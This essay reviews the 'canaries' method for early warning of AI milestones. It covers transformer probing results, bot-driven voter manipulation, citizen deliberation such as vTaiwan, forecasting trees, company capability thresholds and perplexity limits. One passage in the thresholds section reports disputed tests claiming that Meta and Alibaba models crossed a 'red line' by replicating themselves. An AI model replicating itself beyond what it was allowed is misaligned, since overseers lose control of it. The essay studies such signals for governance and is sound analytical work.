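
AI has clearly reached the milestone for mathematical reasoning, which was the ability to develop and search for proofs and follow logical deductions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann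 Hypothesis* (2026). Proving the hypothesis goes far beyond what the average adult can do, which is the standard for HLMI.

Neural networks had learned to bind variables before then, which fits the arrow from the first canary to mathematics. This is weak support, because many other things had also improved. *Assign and Add* (2026) looks more closely at the connection by studying how small transformers learn to combine variable binding with modular addition, which starts again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Because the task was built to require binding, the experiment can't show that a system needs it for mathematics in general.

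The missing pass marks cause the most trouble for flexible memory. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave three older open models descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them. They then asked what one box contained. The models collected the relevant facts all at once when the question came, whereas a person might update a mental picture after each instruction.

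Tang and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, but probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, counting only objects the text had mentioned. When an object was removed from a box, the models also suppressed it everywhere, not just in that box. Tang and colleagues used these findings to predict several kinds of error, which they then confirmed.

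The models met part of the definition of flexible memory, since they could store facts and retrieve them to answer a new question. But they were poor at modifying what they had stored, an ability that arrows B, C and E rely on. For arrow F, the relevant evidence is that Llama3-70B can apply an abstract rule to new words, which is arguably a simple form of analogical reasoning. A closely related model, Llama-3.1-70B, was among the three that Tang and colleagues studied. Arrow F looks wrong if flexible memory means keeping an up-to-date record of the world, because analogy seems to have come first, but it may be right if flexible memory only means finding earlier information again.

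Continual learning has the same problem. A language model with fixed weights can write notes and read them later, so the whole system can use information it acquired after training. Experts might disagree about whether this counts as continual learning or whether the network itself must change. The organisers could have settled this in advance by setting a pass mark, such as requiring a system to learn a new job over a month, without retraining by its developers, while keeping its old skills.

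It is even harder to say whether AI can posit unobservables. Cremer and Whittlestone define this ability partly by what the visual features of a scene leave out, but a model that reads only text has no visual scene. Such a model can write fluently about people's intentions, which might reflect a general concept of intention or just familiar patterns of words. Li and Webb's networks had identical scores but different mechanisms, which is a reason not to assume that fluent writing reflects a general concept.

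### Voter manipulation

In their other illustration, which concerns an effect on society, Cremer and Whittlestone ask which advances in AI would make it cheaper or more effective to manipulate voters. They would interview people who do this work, such as managers of online political campaigns, consulting firms that influence opinion abroad, and government organisations that run fake accounts. These people know what still limits them, but they have reasons not to tell a researcher.

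Cremer and Whittlestone did not carry out the interviews. They assumed language would be the main bottleneck, because people often stop talking to a social bot (an automated account that poses as a person) once they notice what it is. Specialists in language technology, developmental linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the milestones towards a more convincing bot. Their example of a possible canary is sentiment analysis, in which a program judges the feeling or attitude a text expresses.

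The assumption about language was reasonable, and chatbots have since largely removed that bottleneck. But sentiment analysis looks like a poor canary. Programs could already do it fairly well in 2021, and developers did not have to perfect it before building a convincing chatbot. General language models learned to recognise sentiment along with much else. A better warning sign would have been a direct measure of the bottleneck, such as how long people keep talking to a bot without being told it is one.

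Even that would be a sign only of a more capable tool. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that researchers dispute how much earlier attempts at algorithmic manipulation affected elections. A bot can hold someone's attention without changing their mind, and any change may fade before election day. An experiment that compares people's opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot measures persuasion among people who have agreed to talk. In a real campaign, voters can ignore the bot, and the other side may have bots of its own.

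Counting automated accounts or AI-generated advertisements doesn't show whether bots changed an election result either, because it only measures how much effort campaigns made. Researchers would have to estimate how many voters the bots reached, how those people would otherwise have voted, and whether enough of them changed their vote or stayed at home to exceed the winning margin.

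## What should follow a warning, and who has used the method?

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted two groups to respond to a canary. Analysts and officials would track progress towards it and prepare for what might come next, while citizens would debate what they wanted from the technology. The proposal gives much more detail about finding canaries than about either response.

### Tracking progress and preparing policy

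Most of this work would start before AI reaches the canary. In their 2020 version, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest software that collects and flags new publications on the capability, along with benchmarks to measure progress. People could forecast that progress on Metaculus, a website for estimating the chances of future events. The organisers would also periodically show their experts the latest measurements and ask for new forecasts, such as a 20% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one.

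Other researchers would test the arrows on the map. For example, they could study whether better memory structures improve performance in brittle environments, where rewards come late. Such an experiment needs only partial progress on memory, so it could show that an arrow is wrong well before AI reaches either milestone. If better memory made no difference, the organisers would have a reason to remove the arrow, and flexible memory might stop being a canary.

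Governments would prepare their responses in advance. If AI began to make substantial progress on the tasks of one occupation, officials could plan more urgently for unemployment there. In the voter manipulation example, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that regulators could monitor or restrict research on sentiment analysis. Restriction is a much stronger response, and companies also use sentiment analysis for harmless things like sorting customer reviews. Cremer and Whittlestone don't say how confident a government should be in an arrow before restricting research because of it.

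### Giving citizens something to debate

Cremer and Whittlestone's democratic argument starts from who controls AI. Only governments, defence agencies and very large companies can afford the most ambitious projects. Companies can lobby against rules they dislike, and defence agencies can classify their research. Developers also know far more about what is coming than the people AI will affect. Those people can't study every development, and money for public deliberation is limited, so Cremer and Whittlestone want to direct attention and funding towards technologies that people can already assess and still influence.

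A canary would give the debate a specific subject, which would help organisers decide whom to invite. That is hard when the subject is the future of AI in general. If the warning concerns software that could soon do most of a translator's work, the organisers can invite translators and their clients.

Participatory technology assessments include citizens' juries, deliberative polls (which survey people after they have studied and discussed an issue) and scenario exercises. Supporters argue that non-experts often learn the technical background quickly, and that they know things about using a technology that its developers don't. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that researchers struggle to compare the results because assessments have different goals. They also distinguish real participation from consultations that merely legitimise a decision already taken. That distinction matters for their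 suggestion that AI companies could run assessments themselves, since a company has an interest in how its own product is judged.

Their example of success is Taiwan, where volunteers from the civic technology group g0v worked with the government to create a consultation process called vTaiwan. A typical consultation starts with a proposed topic and published background material. People then give their opinions online, often through a program called Polis, where they write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other's statements, which limits arguments. Polis groups participants by how they voted and shows which statements have support across groups. Officials, companies and other interested people discuss these results in a broadcast meeting, and the government decides whether to turn them into rules.

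vTaiwan's best-known consultation, in 2015, was about Uber. Participants who disagreed about the company still agreed on matters such as insurance, and this helped shape new taxi rules. By 2018, vTaiwan had covered 26 topics, and about 80% had reportedly led to some government action. This is encouraging, but the government might have acted on some of those topics anyway, and it had no obligation to follow the results.

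Uber was also already operating in Taiwan, so drivers and passengers could draw on experience. A canary is supposed to start the discussion before the product exists, when nobody has used it, which weakens one of the best arguments for asking non-experts. Translators would still know which parts of their work a client can't check, and that is useful to know before the software arrives.

Anyone interested could join vTaiwan, so its participants weren't necessarily typical of the population. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, mention citizens' assemblies as another option. Organisers select non-experts at random and give them enough background to make substantive decisions. An assembly seems better suited to discussing a canary's warning, because few people would volunteer to discuss a technology they have never heard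 of.

An organisation would also need to be in place when the warning comes, perhaps years after the experts drew the map. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, note that participatory assessments of self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration were one-off exercises. They propose a permanent observatory for AI in the nuclear industry, with an annual survey of how people use AI and regular workshops for AI experts, nuclear experts and members of the public. A similar observatory could keep a canary map up to date and start the assessment when needed.

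### Would there be enough time?

Suppose it takes six months to establish that AI has reached a canary, then nine months to consult citizens and another eighteen to pass a law. The canary must come at least 33 months before the event it warns of for the law to pass in time. If it comes only two years before, there is time to consult citizens but not to pass the law afterwards.

Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the lead time will vary, and suggest that future maps include time estimates so that people can choose canaries that give early enough warning. This would bring back some of the date forecasting the method was meant to avoid, although estimating the time between two neighbouring milestones is probably easier than estimating the date of HLMI.

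Canaries for fast or discontinuous progress pose a harder problem, because they are likely to leave the least time to respond. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted these canaries most, since the effects of such progress are the most difficult to manage. People would have to carry out the assessment and agree on a response before AI reached the canary, which would then trigger that response.

The time needed to notice a canary may also be growing. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that companies use some of their most capable models internally before releasing them, or never release them. So someone who follows publications and public benchmarks could learn of a canary months after the developer did. Cremer and Whittlestone's plan for tracking progress relies heavily on published research, so it would probably need rules requiring companies to report what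 their unreleased models can do.

Governments can also prepare in ways that depend less on warnings. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that recommends making society more resilient. Governments would reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harms can spread and keep the ability to change course, rather than rely on predictions of how likely and how severe each harm is. This would help even if a canary came too late or nobody noticed it. But no government can strengthen everything at once, so a canary could still help it decide where to start.

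### Could the map help developers?

Researchers can also use a map of what AI must learn next to choose their projects. Cremer and Whittlestone raised this problem in 2020, and in 2021 they warned that the method might improve the field's research roadmap and speed up the advances it was meant to prepare people for. They advise caution but think the benefits of informing the public are likely to outweigh the drawbacks.

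Cremer and Whittlestone's map seems unlikely to give developers much help, because its milestones came from limitations that experts were willing to describe in interviews, and researchers were already working on memory, reasoning about causes and learning from less data. A better map would carry more risk. If a panel discovered that some neglected capability would make many others possible, that capability would be an excellent canary, but the finding would also show developers what to work on. The organisers could keep the finding confidential, but then citizens couldn't debate it.

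The benchmarks may do more to speed up progress than the map does. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, recommend competitions partly because they encourage progress as well as measure it. They expect that better evaluation could help speed up progress in robotics. Competitions don't always succeed at this, and they understand that Amazon ended its contest after 2017 for robots that pick and stow items because the company was disappointed with the progress. Still, a government that publishes a benchmark for a canary should expect some developers to try to meet it.

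### Who chooses the event?

The method starts with choosing an event to warn about, and whoever chooses it decides what is worth a warning. In the main example, Cremer and Whittlestone chose HLMI themselves, partly because earlier forecasting studies had focused on it. Warehouse workers might instead have chosen the arrival of robots that can pack boxes.

Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that affected citizens could help identify the first concerns, but their proposal otherwise brings citizens in only after experts have drawn the map and AI has reached a canary. By then it is too late to ask for a different map. A simple remedy would be to consult citizens twice, first to choose the event and again when the warning comes. This would cost more, but without the first consultation the proposal's claim to be democratic is fairly weak.

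### Citations, but no full trial

Cremer and Whittlestone's 2020 paper won the best paper award at its workshop. They wrote that their first results would form the basis for a full study with a broader range of experts. A year later they still called the method a prototype, and the version they republished in 2024 still ends with a request for someone to test it. Nobody appears to have published a full trial, in which a group of experts draws the map and chooses the canaries. There is also no sign that a canary has ever led to a participatory assessment.

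Leech and colleagues cite the canaries paper in a single sentence, as one of two examples of people trying participatory assessments on highly technical projects. But Cremer and Whittlestone only proposed such assessments.

The review by Leech and colleagues makes much more use of Cremer's separate study of the expert interviews than of the method for turning the experts' answers into warnings. It takes five disagreements about neural networks from that study. These concern abstraction, generalisation, causal models, long-term planning and whether AI must learn by intervening in a real environment. Leech and colleagues add a sixth, about learning from only a few examples.

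Whittlestone wrote a proposal for government monitoring of AI with Jack Clark of Anthropic in the same year as the canaries paper. It resembles that paper in starting from Collingridge's dilemma, and it lists early warning systems among the benefits of monitoring. But it does not cite the canaries paper, and it chooses signals differently. Governments would decide what to measure according to their policy needs, without asking experts to draw a map.

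Whittlestone and Clark also pay more attention to the inputs to AI, such as computing power and data, which they argue can sometimes give an earlier warning than test scores. For instance, a government that knew who was using very large amounts of computing power could tell which companies were likely to release highly capable language models. Tracking these inputs avoids having to decide whether AI has really acquired something like flexible memory, but it gives less information about what the new models will be able to do.

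They also warn that a government might set up a measurement office with little connection to policymakers, and they recommend starting with small projects that answer a specific policy need. The canary method has the same weakness, because Cremer and Whittlestone don't name anyone who must act when AI reaches a canary. Some of Whittlestone's earlier thinking probably carried over into the monitoring proposal, but the shared author and problem don't show that the canary method influenced it.

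### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed another way to find early indicators, called conditional trees, and tested it between May 2022 and October 2023. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. Its "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Experts proposed nearer-term events that might change the answer, and the institute looked for the most informative ones.

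An indicator is informative if learning whether it happened would change the forecast a lot. There are several ways to measure this, and the average change is a simple one. Suppose that forecasters give an event X a 4% chance, and consider three invented indicators:

| Indicator | Chance it happens | Chance of X if it happens | Chance of X if it doesn't | Average change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
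| A | 10% | 13% | 3% | 1.8 points |
| B | 50% | 5% | 3% | 1.0 point |
| C | 1% | 50% | about 3.5% | 0.9 points |

For A, the forecast has a 10% chance of rising by 9 points and a 90% chance of falling by 1 point, so the average size of the change is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 points. C would be the most alarming if it happened, but it is so unlikely that forecasters learn less on average from watching for it than from watching for A or B.

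Counting arrows on a canary map ignores how likely each milestone is, so it can't be used to make this comparison. An indicator in a conditional tree also doesn't have to cause anything. A sharp rise in the price of insurance against AI accidents could be a good indicator without helping to cause an accident. But officials can't tell from the numbers alone why an indicator matters, which they need to know if they want to intervene.

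In this study, experts and forecasters choose the signal, which triggers a new forecast. The public has a small part, since anyone can use Metaculus to forecast the ultimate question and the four indicators that the study found most informative. Participants estimate what will happen but don't decide what should be done.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks are the closest thing to canaries in regular use. In them, a company names levels of capability at which it promises stronger precautions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Warnings of this kind have therefore led to action, but no one has shown that a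 canary has.

The companies choose the thresholds, however, and can change them. According to Bello, Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" certain groups make and use them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met a very literal reading of this wording, but said the model did not reach the level of risk it had meant. It rewrote the threshold in May. The new wording may well be better, but outsiders have little reason to trust a warning when the company that would have to respond can redefine what counts as one. The European Union's code of practice also lets each company set its own risk tiers.

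An outside body would still need an agreed test. According to Bello, researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same models and found that none had. Flexible memory has the same problem because it lacks pass marks.

Thresholds also tend to come later than canaries, because a company's threshold usually describes the dangerous ability itself. The public has no direct part in setting them. A proposal from Finland and Norway, backed by signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission, would create an institution that could call states together when AI crosses a threshold. A warning would then at least start a political discussion, though one between governments.

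### Perplexity

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be a much simpler signal. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower number means better prediction. A regulator could set a limit and require a developer to show adequate safeguards before training a model that would score below it.

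Anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate perplexity, an advantage the canaries lack. Predicting text well also supports many other abilities, which makes it somewhat like a potent node.

However, such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. In Cremer and Whittlestone's terms, perplexity is not a bottleneck, because developers can reach the same capabilities another way. A causal graph is meant to reveal this sort of problem before anyone bases a rule on the signal. Citizens would also have little to debate, because they can't tell from a perplexity of 8 what a model could do to their jobs.
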